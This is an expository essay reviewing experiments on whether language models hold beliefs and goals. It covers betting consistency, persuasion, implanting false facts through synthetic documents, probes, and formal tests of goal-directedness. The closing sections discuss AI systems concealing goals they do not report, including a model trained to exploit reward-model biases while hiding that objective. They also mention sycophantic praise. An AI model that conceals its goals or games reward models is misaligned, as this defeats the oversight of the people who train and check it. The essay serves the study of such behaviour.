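*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) tested nine models on 500 cases in each of three areas. The models had to judge whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was secretly a werewolf, and which of two versions of a survey experiment had produced the higher average result.

Each case had 16 prompts. Three asked how likely something was, as a number, on a five-point scale or as a choice of range. One asked for a plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient. The other twelve also asked for a decision but set the stakes. Four gave a probability above which the model should act, four offered a bet, and four specified how much worse one kind of mistake was than the other.

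The stakes were equivalent in these three forms. Suppose a bet wins r points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point otherwise. If p is the probability of disease, the bet is worth taking when p × r is greater than 1 − p, or p is greater than 1/(r + 1). With r = 4, this threshold is 20 per cent. A model that takes this bet should also screen the patient when told to act at 20 per cent, or when told that missing a case is four times as bad as screening a healthy person.

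Smolin and Wilder then supposed that a single number z, between 0 and 1, lay behind all 16 answers about a case. For each yes-or-no prompt they used this formula:

logit Pr(yes) = α + β × logit(z)

Here logit(x) is the logarithm of the odds x/(1 − x). Each prompt has its own α and β, which stay the same from case to case, and β must be positive, so a higher z always makes "yes" more likely. Without some restriction like this, the exercise would show nothing, because one number can in principle encode any behaviour. They estimated z from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the others.

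This worked well for the most capable models, including GPT-5.6 Terra. The predictions put pairs of cases in the right order 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, and accounted for 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in the answers. Adding a second hidden number did not detectably improve them. The predictions also held up fairly well when Smolin and Wilder fitted the formula to two areas, or two ways of setting the stakes, and tested it on the third. For the best models, the model's stated probability alone was enough to recover over 90 per cent of the predictive performance.

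Weaker models were much less predictable. They often needed a higher z to accept a bet than to make the equivalent decision about screening. Smolin and Wilder suggest that even these models may have degrees of belief that they don't reliably turn into the numbers and decision rules a prompt asks for.

An interpreter who sees only choices can explain them by different combinations of probabilities and desires, as in the example of the woman with the umbrella. Smolin and Wilder limit this ambiguity by telling the model what each outcome is worth and by tying the scale of z to the probability that the model states. Their estimate therefore depends partly on that stated probability and on the assumption that the model adopts the payoffs in the prompt.

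A much simpler system could also produce some of these results. For example, a hospital calculator could turn a patient's age, weight and medical history into a risk score and apply a separate cut-off for each prompt. That one number would predict all its answers about kidneys, but few people would say that the calculator believed anything about the patient. It could not play Werewolf, whereas the language models handled all three areas. But the experiment shows that one estimate guides many decisions about a case, not whether the model draws any further conclusions from that estimate.

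Wilder's blog post *do llms have beliefs* gives a reason to care less about this difference. Leonard Savage proved that an agent whose preferences are coherent enough must act as if it were maximising expected utility under some set of probabilities, and Wilder proposes to call those probabilities the agent's belief. This is close to pure interpretationism, since belief then requires only the pattern of choices.

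Smolin and Wilder also asked whose belief z might be. They had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, reason about each of 30 cases per area five times, and asked for a probability five times after each piece of reasoning. Typically, about half the variation in the answers to a case depended on which piece of reasoning preceded them. The candidate believer is therefore at least partly the individual conversation, and some of its beliefs may be written in the text so far.

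### When models bet against what they say

Earlier results were less favourable. *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on three kinds of consistency.

Pal and colleagues first tested how models update their estimates. A model estimated the probability that a patient had diabetes from some of the patient's measurements, then again after seeing the rest. It was also asked how likely the new measurements were with and without diabetes, and Pal and colleagues used its answers to calculate what the second estimate should have been. If a model's first estimate is 30 per cent and its answers imply that the new measurements are twice as likely with diabetes as without, its second estimate should be about 46 per cent. The actual and calculated second estimates typically differed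 by about 24 percentage points for the most consistent model and about 50 for the least. Some of this difference could come from poor answers to the question about the measurements, which is difficult. But for every model except GPT-4o, the second estimate also predicted the diagnosis less well than the first, even though it was based on more information.

For the second kind, Pal and colleagues took open questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, asked each model for its probability, and then had it bet at the market's odds. A model that gives an event a probability of 60 per cent should bet against it if the market's probability is 70 per cent. No model bet on the right side more than 79 per cent of the time, and the GPT models often bet on the wrong side in a majority of cases. Still, the bets were not random, since each model mostly kept betting in the same direction when the instructions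 changed how heavily it should weigh large losses.

This looks like the man in the office, who consistently acts in a way that doesn't fit what he says. But a model may simply bet on whichever outcome it rates as more likely, and so bet *on* the event to which it gives a probability of 60 per cent. Pal and colleagues checked that most of the models could bet correctly in artificial settings such as a fair coin toss, but a fair coin would not reveal this habit, since neither side is more likely. The models were also told in the prompt that the market was fair, and a model that took this to mean the odds were right would have no reason to prefer either side.

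In the third test, the user challenged a model's answer by saying it was wrong. A consistent model should stand by its confident answers more often than its doubtful ones. On a scale from −1 to +1, GPT-4o scored 0.84 overall and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.44. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.59 when its confidence was measured by how often it repeated an answer when asked again, and 0.04 when it was measured by the probabilities the model assigned to its words. The same behaviour therefore looks fairly consistent or hardly consistent, depending on which measure we call the model's belief. Smolin and Wilder do not have to choose between such measures, because they treat every answer as a noisy sign of something else.

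### Whether the choice reveals more than the number

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, worked out what conditions a stated probability must meet to explain a model's decisions. Their one assumption about what the model wants is that how much it values a diagnosis depends only on whether the patient is ill. Without this assumption, we could explain any diagnosis by saying that the model wanted to give it to patients with exactly these symptoms.

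Two conditions follow. First, the stated probability must include everything that the model's choice reveals about the patient. Suppose a model gives each of a hundred patients a 30 per cent chance of heart disease but diagnoses it in only some of them. If those patients are ill more often than the rest, the model's choices used information that it left out of the stated probability. Second, as the stated probability rises, the model's choices must shift towards those that make more sense if the patient is ill.

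Yamin and colleagues tested GPT-5 with minimal and with high reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four tasks, which covered heart disease, diabetes, and fever and crying in children. They asked each model for probabilities and decisions in separate conversations. All 16 pairings of model and task failed the first condition. Knowing a model's decision as well as the probability it gave reduced the error in predicting who was ill by an average of about 5 per cent for DeepSeek and for GPT-5 with high reasoning, 6 per cent for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, and 15 per cent for Llama. Nine pairings clearly passed the second condition, six were compatible with a weaker version of it, and the remaining one, Llama on fever, failed.

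The man in the office would fail the first condition badly, because anyone who wanted to know the date would do better to watch him than to ask him. But a model can fail it merely by rounding its answers. If it reports both 27 and 33 per cent as 30 but decides by the unrounded figures, its decisions will reveal more than its answers do. Rounding could explain the small failures of the stronger models, but a failure as large as Llama's is harder to explain that way.

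Yamin and colleagues also prove that if a model meets both conditions, some roughly rational agent who really held the stated probabilities would behave exactly as the model does in the task. They point out that this does not show that the model holds those probabilities, since a sufficiently sophisticated deceiver could also pass. Their tests can show that a stated belief doesn't account for what a model does, but passing them shows only that the model acts as if it believed what it said.

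### Splitting an agent's regret

When an agent makes a bad move, it may be wrong about its situation, want the wrong thing, or fail to act on what it believes and wants. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tries to distinguish these causes by looking inside a model as it acts. The model, gpt-oss-20b, moved one square at a time through a nine-by-nine grid drawn in text, where it had to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. It made 3,194 moves in 200 runs.

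Okcu and colleagues estimated the agent's beliefs by training probes, small separate programs that read information from a model's internal activity. The probes gave probabilities for where the agent was, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. To estimate the agent's values, they looked for the numbers that would make its actual moves most likely, assuming it tended to move towards whatever it valued more.

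Write V(s, a) for the value of where action a leads from situation s, and E for an average over situations, weighted by the decoded belief. The expected regret of doing a is what the agent loses, on average, compared with doing the best thing in each situation:

Δ = E[max V(s, a′)] − E[V(s, a)]

The maximum is over all the actions a′ it could have taken. But an agent that doesn't know which situation it is in can't choose a different action for each. The most it can do is pick the single action with the best average, which is worth max E[V(s, a′)]. Adding and subtracting this amount splits the regret in two, so that Δ = R + I:

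R = max E[V(s, a′)] − E[V(s, a)]

I = E[max V(s, a′)] − max E[V(s, a′)]

R is the belief-action gap, the loss an agent suffers by not doing what was best given its belief. I is the value of perfect information, the loss that even a perfectly consistent agent would suffer from its uncertainty.

Suppose an agent thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the key is to its right and a 40 per cent chance that it is to its left. Moving towards the key is worth 10, moving away is worth 0, and going up is worth 4 wherever the key is. The agent goes up. If it had known where the key was, it would have got 10, so its expected regret is 6. Going right was worth 6 on average, 2 more than going up, so R is 2. The remaining 4 is I, the regret that the agent could not have avoided by reasoning better about what to do.

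Okcu and colleagues calculated these quantities both before the model began to reason, when they forced it to choose at once, and after it had finished reasoning. The held-out moves are those in situations that were not in the probes' training data.

| | All moves, before | All moves, after | Held-out moves, before | Held-out moves, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected regret Δ | 0.681 | 0.582 | 0.700 | 0.670 |
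| Belief-action gap R | 0.467 | 0.268 | 0.316 | 0.199 |
| Value of perfect information I | 0.214 | 0.314 | 0.384 | 0.472 |
| Spread of the decoded belief (entropy) | 1.494 | 2.085 | 2.788 | 3.020 |

After reasoning, the model's moves fitted its decoded beliefs and values better, although the decoded beliefs had become vaguer. On held-out situations, the probe identified the agent's exact square 35 per cent of the time before reasoning and only 13 per cent afterwards. The improvement in the model's moves therefore doesn't seem to come from a more precise belief about its location.

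The figures depend on estimates that are not very good. The inferred values predicted only 29 per cent of held-out moves before reasoning and 45 per cent afterwards, while guessing among four directions would get about 25 per cent. If the inferred values are wrong, a sensible move will look inconsistent with them. The researchers fitted the values separately at the two stages, so part of the fall in R may only reflect a better second fit. The growing vagueness is also suspicious, because the model had the whole grid throughout. Perhaps the last words of its reasoning are about which way to go, so the probe finds less there about where it is.

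Okcu and colleagues have more direct evidence of a gap, which doesn't depend on the inferred values. In three cases the model correctly reported that a wall blocked a direction and then moved that way. They also tracked the model's leading choice of move as it reasoned. Across 682 changes in that choice, its reports about the grid switched between right and wrong only 14 times. In 66 of the 161 switches from a good move to a bad one, all six of its reports stayed correct. The model sometimes fails to act on something it says, which differs from the case of the man in the office, who acts on something he denies. We would hesitate to say that a person believed a wall was there if she kept walking into it, unless she did so rarely and we could see what had distracted her.

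### Talking a model out of its opinion

In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured how much a model's stated positions and actions change over a long session. They recorded the model's stated position on a question and its actions in a task where each choice implied a position. Then they had it debate another model, face ten rounds of persuasion, read long texts or do its own research, and measured both again. The debates were about moral dilemmas and safety, and the reading was about politics. The table gives the percentages of stated positions and actions that shifted.

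| | Debate: stated | Debate: behaviour | Reading: stated | Reading: behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 | 40.6 | 13.5 | 10.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 | 40.0 | 18.4 | 17.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 | 23.9 | 12.2 | 9.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 | 17.8 | 6.7 | 15.6 |

The models' actions changed too, which we might not expect if they were only repeating what their opponents had said. But the two columns don't match closely. GPT-5 changed what it said more than what it did, and Claude Sonnet 4 did the opposite. The figures are also totals, so a model could have changed its words on one set of questions and its actions on another. Under persuasion, stated positions changed early and then levelled off, while behaviour kept changing as the conversation grew longer.

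It is doubtful whether the models were responding to evidence. GPT-5 changed its stated position 73 per cent of the time when the persuader offered information, but also 66 per cent of the time when it appealed to empathy and 64 per cent when it cited prominent people. An appeal to empathy can be a good reason in a moral dilemma, but an agent that changes its position almost equally often for every kind of argument is probably yielding to pressure. The experiment also gives no evidence that the change would outlast the session, so a user who opened a new conversation might get the original opinion again.

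### Training a model on one kind of reaction

Training can make more lasting changes. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts from Aaron Beck's theory, which underlies cognitive behavioural therapy, that a core belief about oneself, such as "I am incapable", shapes how a person reacts to events, what they notice and how they explain things. If so, a model that learned only the reactions might also acquire the core belief and its other effects.

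Wu and colleagues wrote short first-person reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus, from the point of view of someone with one of six core beliefs. Three were that one is worthless, unlovable or incapable, and the other three were their opposites. They trained ten open models, with between 1.7 and 70 billion parameters, on about 340 reactions for each belief. Then they gave each model 96 situations with six possible replies, one for each belief, and looked at the kinds of question it had not trained on. These covered general views of oneself, rules for living, coping, attention and the causes of events. Before training, a model chose each belief's reply 16.7 per cent of the time on average. Afterwards, it chose the trained belief's reply 14 to 24 percentage points more often.

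On factual quizzes, models trained on the reactions of someone who feels incapable answered "I don't know" about three to six times as often as models trained on the opposite belief, even though both could answer the questions correctly and none of the training examples was a factual question. When Wu and colleagues removed the "I don't know" option, the two groups got about the same number right. In most of the models, training on the other two negative beliefs had a much smaller effect, so a gloomy tone doesn't explain the result well. In one model, Gemma 4 E4B, the three effects were closer in size.

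A model that knows the answer and says that it doesn't is acting as if it believed it was incapable. Other results make that belief harder to attribute. The models' judgements changed about other people as well as themselves, even about a person called Jordan who never appeared in training. Someone who believes that she is incapable has no reason to think the same of Jordan. Wu and colleagues also found that in one model, Llama 3.1 8B, most of the shift was independent of the situation. When they subtracted the model's preference for each reply after a neutral opening, the shift fell from about 22 points to 6 and no longer favoured the trained belief in particular. Perhaps the models acquired a general outlook in which people fail at things, and "it believes that it is incapable" describes that outlook only roughly. Crane would expect descriptions of people's beliefs to be rough in the same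 way.

### Implanting a false fact

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, compared three ways of making a model accept a false claim, such as that cakes bake best at 450°F instead of 350°F. They asserted the claim persuasively in the prompt, edited the parts of the network that seemed to store the fact, or trained the model on 40,000 invented documents, including articles and textbooks, from a world where the claim was true. They implanted 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, from plausible news to the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

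Editing mostly failed. The prompt and the documents both worked well as long as nobody challenged the model. It used the false temperature when writing code for a smart oven, and even in inferences several steps away, such as estimating a bakery's spending on equipment maintenance, where the temperature matters only because hot ovens wear out.

Slocum and colleagues tested whether models would keep a false fact when challenged. They told the model that its recent training had included something false and asked it to answer from first principles. They also asked it to find the error in a text that assumed the false fact, and had another model argue against the fact for four turns. Models that had the fact only from the prompt often gave it up, but those trained on documents usually kept it, and longer reasoning made almost no difference.

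This is probably the clearest case in these experiments of two systems acting as if they believed something when only one does so in a way that resembles belief. The prompted model goes along with the claim but does not hold on to it. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) later trained a model to take facts in its prompt more seriously. This worked better than simply asserting the facts, but the model still gave them up more easily in conversation than models trained on documents about a single fact.

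Even after training, results were mixed for very implausible claims. The model that had learned the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but identified the law as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Its reliance on the law varied with the setting, much as Price's half-believer avoids a ladder until he is late for a train.

All experiments that train a model on narrow material call for caution for another reason, which is that the model may answer inconsistently. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) compared leading models with models that researchers had trained in this way. Leading models rarely contradicted themselves when asked the same question several times, while the specially trained ones often did. So if a trained model gives the expected answer once, we still need to know how often it would give the opposite one. Slocum and colleagues made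 their training less narrow by mixing in ordinary web pages, partly to stop the model from mentioning cakes when nobody had asked.

### Scoring the results

We can judge these results by the four tests that distinguished belief from similar states in people. "Not tested" means the study did not vary what the test requires it to vary.

| Study | Combines with different desires | Responds to evidence | Supports inference | Persists across situations |
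|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smolin and Wilder, best models | Yes, with payoffs set by the prompt | Not tested | Only to decisions | Yes, across ways of asking |
| Pal and colleagues | Poorly, in bets | Poorly | Not tested | Varies with the subject |
| Yamin and colleagues | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Mostly, when the wording changed |
| Okcu and colleagues | Not tested | Reports mostly accurate | Not tested | Not tested |
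| Geng and colleagues | Not tested | Moves, perhaps for poor reasons | Not tested | Often not, in a long session |
| Wu and colleagues | Partly, across tasks | Not tested | Partly | Yes, at 44 to 88 per cent strength in other roles |
| Slocum and colleagues, fact in the prompt | Yes, across tasks | Gives way easily | Yes | Not when challenged |
| Slocum and colleagues, plausible fact from documents | Yes, across tasks | Resists argument | Yes | Yes |

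The column on evidence is the hardest to interpret. Slocum and colleagues count it in favour of belief when a model resists argument, while Geng and colleagues treat it as a risk when a model gives in. Neither result can be judged without knowing what evidence the model had. It is fairly reasonable for a model that has read 40,000 documents about baking at 450°F to resist one critic, even a correct one. To test for belief, researchers would have to vary the quality of the argument while keeping its tone the same, then see whether good arguments change the model's answers more.

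"Different desires" also needs qualifying, because the goals came from the researchers' prompts, except perhaps in Wu and colleagues' tasks. If a model screens a patient because it was prompted to treat missed cases as especially bad, it has combined an estimate with a goal, but the goal may not be something it wants. This may matter as little for telling belief from as-if behaviour as it does when an employee's goals come from her boss.

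### Looking for beliefs inside the model

Most of these studies judge a model by what it produces. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, argue that we should examine its internal workings instead. We can learn how likely a person thinks something is by offering her bets, but a model can't spend its winnings and may not care about them. At the time, models also did little except produce text. We can, however, record everything that happens in a model's network, change any part and run it again. Models now act as agents, so their limited behaviour is a weaker objection to judging them by what they do, but access to their networks is still an advantage.

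Herrmann and Levinstein look for an internal mark by which a model distinguishes true sentences from false ones, and set four conditions for calling it belief-like. A representation can meet each of them to a greater or lesser degree:

- Accuracy: the sentences that it marks as true should mostly be true, on subjects where we would expect the model to be right.
- Coherence: the marks should fit together, so that a sentence and its negation don't both count as true.
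- Uniformity: the same mark should work across different subjects.
- Use: the model should rely on the mark in producing its output.

The first two are close to Davidson's principle of charity, applied to a network instead of a speaker. Early probes failed on them. *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) describes a test by Levinstein and Herrmann in which a probe that could tell true statements from false ones stopped working when the statements contained "not". The probe had evidently learned to detect something that correlated with truth in its training examples. Later probes did better on accuracy and uniformity, but the evidence about use remains unclear.

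Two of the experiments above bear on whether a model uses the information that researchers can read from it, and their results point in different directions. Okcu and colleagues found a place in the network where they could read how settled the model was on a move. But when they edited the activity there to make the model choose a particular move, they succeeded in 3.6 per cent of cases, no better than with a random edit. They succeeded far more often when they inserted one sentence into the model's reasoning saying that its second choice was correct. This changed the leading choice in every case where the model gave that choice a probability below 0.7, and in 62.5 per cent of cases where the probability was at least 0.95. So information that researchers can read from a network need not control what the model does.

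Wu and colleagues had more success. They worked out how training had changed a model's internal activity on one kind of question, then added that change to an untrained model. In many settings, this moved the untrained model's choices on the other kinds of question towards the same belief. The largest shifts were 30 to 60 per cent of those produced by training. This matters for the objection to Block's machine, in which nothing connected the stored answers. In the experiment, a single internal change altered answers of several kinds, as we would expect if they had a common cause.

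Chalmers's programme of propositional interpretability has the larger aim of explaining AI systems by their propositional attitudes. He proposes "thought logging", which would keep a running record of what a system believes, wants and considers probable. The log for the agent in the grid might record that it believes the door is locked and wants the key. Probes supply at most part of such an entry. They may show that the network carries the information that the door is locked, but the log must also record whether the agent believes this, merely supposes it or is considering it as a possibility.

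Friedman and Duede develop this point using the philosopher Michael Bratman's distinction between believing something and accepting it, which means taking it as settled for some practical purpose. An engineer may accept that a bridge will carry twice the traffic she believes it will, because the consequences of being wrong are so serious. When she plans a picnic beside the same bridge, she uses her actual estimate of the traffic. Acceptance guides action, can be fairly coherent and occurs in every subject area, so an internal state could do well on several of Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions and still not be a belief. We tell acceptance from belief by changing the stakes and the evidence and watching what the person does.

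They have a similar worry about the word "true". A probe that separates true sentences from false ones may be detecting what most experts believe, or what sounds reasonable, since these coincide with the truth for most of the sentences that researchers use. They propose first studying behaviour in many settings, varying a model's training, prompts, tools and how much of the conversation it can see, and only then looking for mechanisms. They borrow a comparison from neuroscience, that someone who studied a single ostrich feather would not discover that birds fly.

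In Slocum and colleagues' experiments, the model abandoned some false facts when someone argued with it and kept others. A standard truth probe did not show this difference, because it classified most of the false facts as true whether they came from the prompt or from documents. Slocum and colleagues then trained a stricter probe specifically to detect false facts, and it detected nearly all of them except the most plausible ones implanted by documents. This probe used features that also respond to hypothetical scenarios. That could mean that the model was only supposing some of these facts, but the probe also responded to how normal a text seemed, and the invented documents contained unusually many words expressing surprise.

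Friedman and Duede go further and suggest that we can often decide when to trust a model by studying its behaviour, without settling whether it has mental states. They may be right about this, but behaviour alone would not show whether one state or many separate ones produced a model's answers, and that matters to anyone who thinks beliefs must be causes. Researchers can also combine behavioural tests with studies of a model's internal states. For example, they could find an internal state that seems to represent a bridge's load, make the consequences of a collapse worse, and check whether the state changes along with the model's decision. If the decision became more cautious while the state stayed the same, the state would be a better candidate for what the model believes than for what it accepts.

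## Attributing goals to AI systems, including goals they do not report

In most of these experiments, the researchers told the model what to aim for. For example, when a model had to bet on a diagnosis, its prompt gave the value of each outcome. But people who worry about AI systems mostly worry about goals that nobody put in a prompt. As Goldstein and Levinstein point out, much of the discussion of AI safety assumes that AI systems will have goals and a view about how to achieve them. As with beliefs, we can ask whether a system has a goal or only behaves as if it did.

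### What it takes to have a goal

Suppose a chatbot praises nearly every poem users show it. It may want to please them, or training may just have left it with a tendency to praise poems. We could find out which by having a user explain that praise irritates her and that she needs to know what is wrong with her poem before a competition. A chatbot that wants to please its users should now criticise the poem, while one that only has the tendency will still tell her it is wonderful.

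Unlike a simple tendency, a goal leads a system to act differently when it learns that different actions will achieve the goal. The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman apply interpretationism to the question of what ChatGPT wants. Under Lederman and Mahowald's definition, we would compare how well several hypotheses explain what ChatGPT does, such as that it wants to help its users, that it wants their approval, or that it wants nothing. The first two predict the same replies in most conversations, because people usually approve of help, but they predict different replies to a user who is proud of a mistaken proof.

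Goldstein and Levinstein think games provide some of the best evidence of this kind, since a player has to plan a series of moves towards an outcome. They consider the way language models play games to be suggestive but not decisive.

Someone might object that wanting something involves taking pleasure in the prospect of it, which a chatbot may be unable to do. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that we can conceive of an agent that acts on its moral desires out of duty, without any pleasure. If they are right, a system could have goals even if it feels nothing.

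### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) gives a way to calculate whether a goal or a tendency better explains a system's behavior. A device hypothesis is a rule that links what the system has just encountered directly to what it does next, such as "when there is a wall in front, turn." Under an agent hypothesis, the system has a particular goal and usually takes one of the best actions for reaching it.

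Let D be the probability that the device hypotheses, averaged together, gave to the actions the system actually took. Let A be the probability that the agent hypotheses gave to them. If we start out thinking that the system is as likely to be an agent as a device, Bayes' rule gives:

P(agent) = A / (A + D)

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle that moved around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The devices could react only to the square in front of them and their own last move. Each agent had the goal of reaching one of the balloons and could make mistakes. The table gives each kind of hypothesis a penalty, the negative logarithm of A or D. Each extra point means the path was about 2.7 times less probable under those hypotheses.

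| What the triangle did | Device penalty | Agent penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
| Reached the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.53 | 72.04 |
| Followed the walls | 20.09 | 45.55 |
| Headed for one balloon, then for another | 64.49 | 30.30 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 |

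The agent hypotheses made the direct path to the magenta balloon about 940 times as probable as the device hypotheses did. They also predicted the clumsy route to the blue balloon better, because that balloon was hard to reach and a simple reaction would hardly ever have led there. The probability that a device produced the random path was 0.92, but only because the device hypotheses predicted that path slightly less badly than the agent hypotheses did.

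The result depends on which hypotheses are on the list. When the triangle changed balloons halfway, it counted as an agent only because Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to change their goals. Otherwise, the agent penalty was 92.14, and the triangle would have counted as a device. None of the four agents aimed to stay near a wall. If one had, the triangle that followed the walls might have looked more like an agent, although the turning rule would still have explained its path very simply.

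A system can count as an agent on this approach even if it only reacts. One part of the Go program AlphaGo chooses strong moves without searching ahead. A full description of how it does this would be a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win" is short and predicts its moves well. Block's machine, with its stored answer for every situation, would presumably count as an agent too. Someone who thinks a goal must be a cause of what a system does will therefore not accept a high P(agent) as enough to show that the system has one. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, also note that Orseau and colleagues tested the method only in small grids.

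### Reversing both the goal and the planning

Orseau and colleagues assume that an agent is fairly good at pursuing its goal. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show what happens if we don't assume this. They divide an agent into a reward function R, which scores each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into behaviour. The complete behaviour, covering what the agent would do in every situation, is its policy π. So:

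p(R) = π

An observer can see at most the policy and has to work out the other two. But for any policy and any reward function whatever, some planner connects them, since a planner could ignore the reward function and produce that policy regardless. Three pairs are especially easy to construct:

- The agent values nothing, and its planner just carries out the policy.
- Each action in the policy earns 1 point and every other action earns 0, and the planner picks whatever earns most at that moment.
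- Each action in the policy *costs* 1 point, and the planner picks whatever earns least.

We can also reverse any pair of planner p and reward function R that seems sensible. Let −p be the planner that treats every reward function as p would treat its opposite, so that (−p)(R) = p(−R). Then (−p)(−R) = p(R) = π. For example, we supposed that the man in the office wants to miss the dinner and acts fairly sensibly. Someone else could suppose that he wants to go and always chooses whatever will keep him from going. Both accounts predict the unanswered call, the late job and everything else he would do.

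This is worse than the ambiguity about the woman with the umbrella, who chose sensibly under both interpretations. More observation can't help either, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer already knows the whole policy.

The reversed account may seem perverse, but a preference for simplicity gives little reason to reject it. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Reversing a pair takes little more than two minus signs, so the two programs have nearly the same length. A strict rule of choosing the shortest program might still exclude one of them, but which one could depend on the programming language. The three easy pairs are also about as short as any pair that yields the policy can be, because every such pair must contain enough information to compute the policy, and these three add almost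 nothing to it.

They also argue that the pair we would find reasonable is longer than these, because it has to specify which of a person's choices are mistakes and how large the mistakes are. In one study, for example, people offered different amounts for goods depending on the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. This part of the argument is less convincing. Human behaviour is complicated, so a reasonable account of somebody, though certainly long, might still be the shortest way to generate their behaviour. Even then, the reversed account would be about as short.

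Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we need "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to value or what counts as sensible, which observation alone can't supply. Davidson's principle of charity is one such assumption. We reject the idea that the man longs to go to the dinner, because that desire would make nearly everything he does unreasonable from his own point of view.

Armstrong and Mindermann were thinking of AI systems that try to infer what people want, but the mathematics also applies to people who try to infer what an AI system wants. We may know more about the system than its behaviour, since its developers know what they rewarded during training, but we can't tell from the rewards alone what the system came to aim at. Developers who reward a chatbot for good ratings could end up with one that wants to help, one that wants approval, or one with a large collection of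 habits that usually earn good ratings.

### Does having a goal depend on the observer?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a measurement shows only how well a system fits the model an observer has chosen for it.

Rajcic and Søgaard begin with a measure by MacDermott and colleagues. On this measure, a mouse in a maze is directed towards some cheese to the extent that we can predict its moves by supposing it is trying to get there. If there is no cheese, every route is as good as every other, and a mouse that wanders about looks the same as one that is searching. MacDermott and colleagues can exclude this case, because on their account a system can't be directed towards something it has no influence over. Rajcic and Søgaard reply with a mouse that will end up in a black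 hole whichever way it goes. They think that whether the mouse has any influence over this outcome depends on how we set up the model.

It is also hard to say which goal the mouse has. It might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and it might want to eat now or secure the cheese for later. If a second mouse is competing for the cheese, each has to guess what the other will do, and the calculations soon become unmanageable.

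Rajcic and Søgaard don't think looking inside a system solves the problem of attributing goals to it. Two systems can pursue the same goal by different internal means. A mouse might also be searching for cheese while representing it only as something yellow, in which case part of what makes cheese its goal lies outside the mouse. To support this, they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and trained another program to predict from a network's weights which task it had learned. The program did no better than chance.

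That experiment is weak evidence, because many different sets of weights can do the same job. Researchers looking for goals can instead examine a network's activity while it runs, as Xu and Rivera did. We could probably also have told many of the 1,000 networks apart by testing them on examples from both tasks.

We can also answer the questions about the cheese by swapping it for another piece, feeding the mouse beforehand or making it wait, and seeing whether the mouse still goes. After enough of these experiments, the only question left may be whether "it wants cheese" or "it wants food" is the more useful description. Schwitzgebel would treat the question of what a person "really" believes the same way.

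Orseau and colleagues' formula limits which goals an observer can attribute to a system, because two people who start from the same hypotheses and probabilities must get the same answer. If they start from different probabilities, a long enough record of the system's behavior will usually bring their answers together, provided that their hypotheses make different predictions. The reversed planner makes the same predictions as the ordinary one, so people who disagree about it need a shared assumption rather than more data.

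Rajcic and Søgaard are sympathetic to the reply that measures of goal-directedness are useful even if the idea behind them is imprecise. They ask only that researchers state their assumptions clearly and use the measures where they fit. They would rather put AI agents in realistic simulations and observe how persistent the agents are and how they respond to norms, without assuming that the agents have intentions. They admit that people may later use the agents in ways the simulations did not cover.

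### Three ways to describe an unreported goal

When the man in the office says that he stayed late to help a colleague, he might be lying to hide that he wants to miss the dinner. He might want to miss it but be unable to say so. Or he might have no such aim, and his dread might make him shrink from anything connected with his host. The same three descriptions could apply to an AI system that acts as if it had a goal it doesn't report. The system may be concealing the goal, it may have the goal but be unable to report it, or it may have a tendency with no goal behind it.

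These descriptions lead us to expect different things if we change the circumstances:

| Change | Concealment | A goal it cannot report | A tendency with no goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block its usual way of getting the result | It looks for another way | It looks for another way | It stops, or repeats what no longer works |
| Remove any advantage in hiding the goal | It reports the goal | It still doesn't report it | It may describe the tendency, but has no goal to report |
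| Vary who is asking and what they could do about it | Its denials vary too | Its answers stay much the same | Its answers stay much the same |

The last two changes can mislead us if researchers have trained a system to deny something, because the system may then deny it to everyone out of habit, even when doing so achieves nothing.

### A model with a hidden objective

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue an objective that it did not report having, and had teams of researchers look for the objective. Most of the teams found it. The objective was to exploit biases in reward models, which are programs that score a language model's answers during training. A reward model might, for example, give higher scores to answers that contain a list.

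Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, studied a replica of this model using an adapter, a small set of additional weights that changes how a model responds. They had planted a known peculiarity in each of hundreds of other models, then trained the adapter on those models until adding it to one of them made that model describe its own peculiarity. They then added the adapter to the replica and asked the replica 100 general questions about how it behaved.

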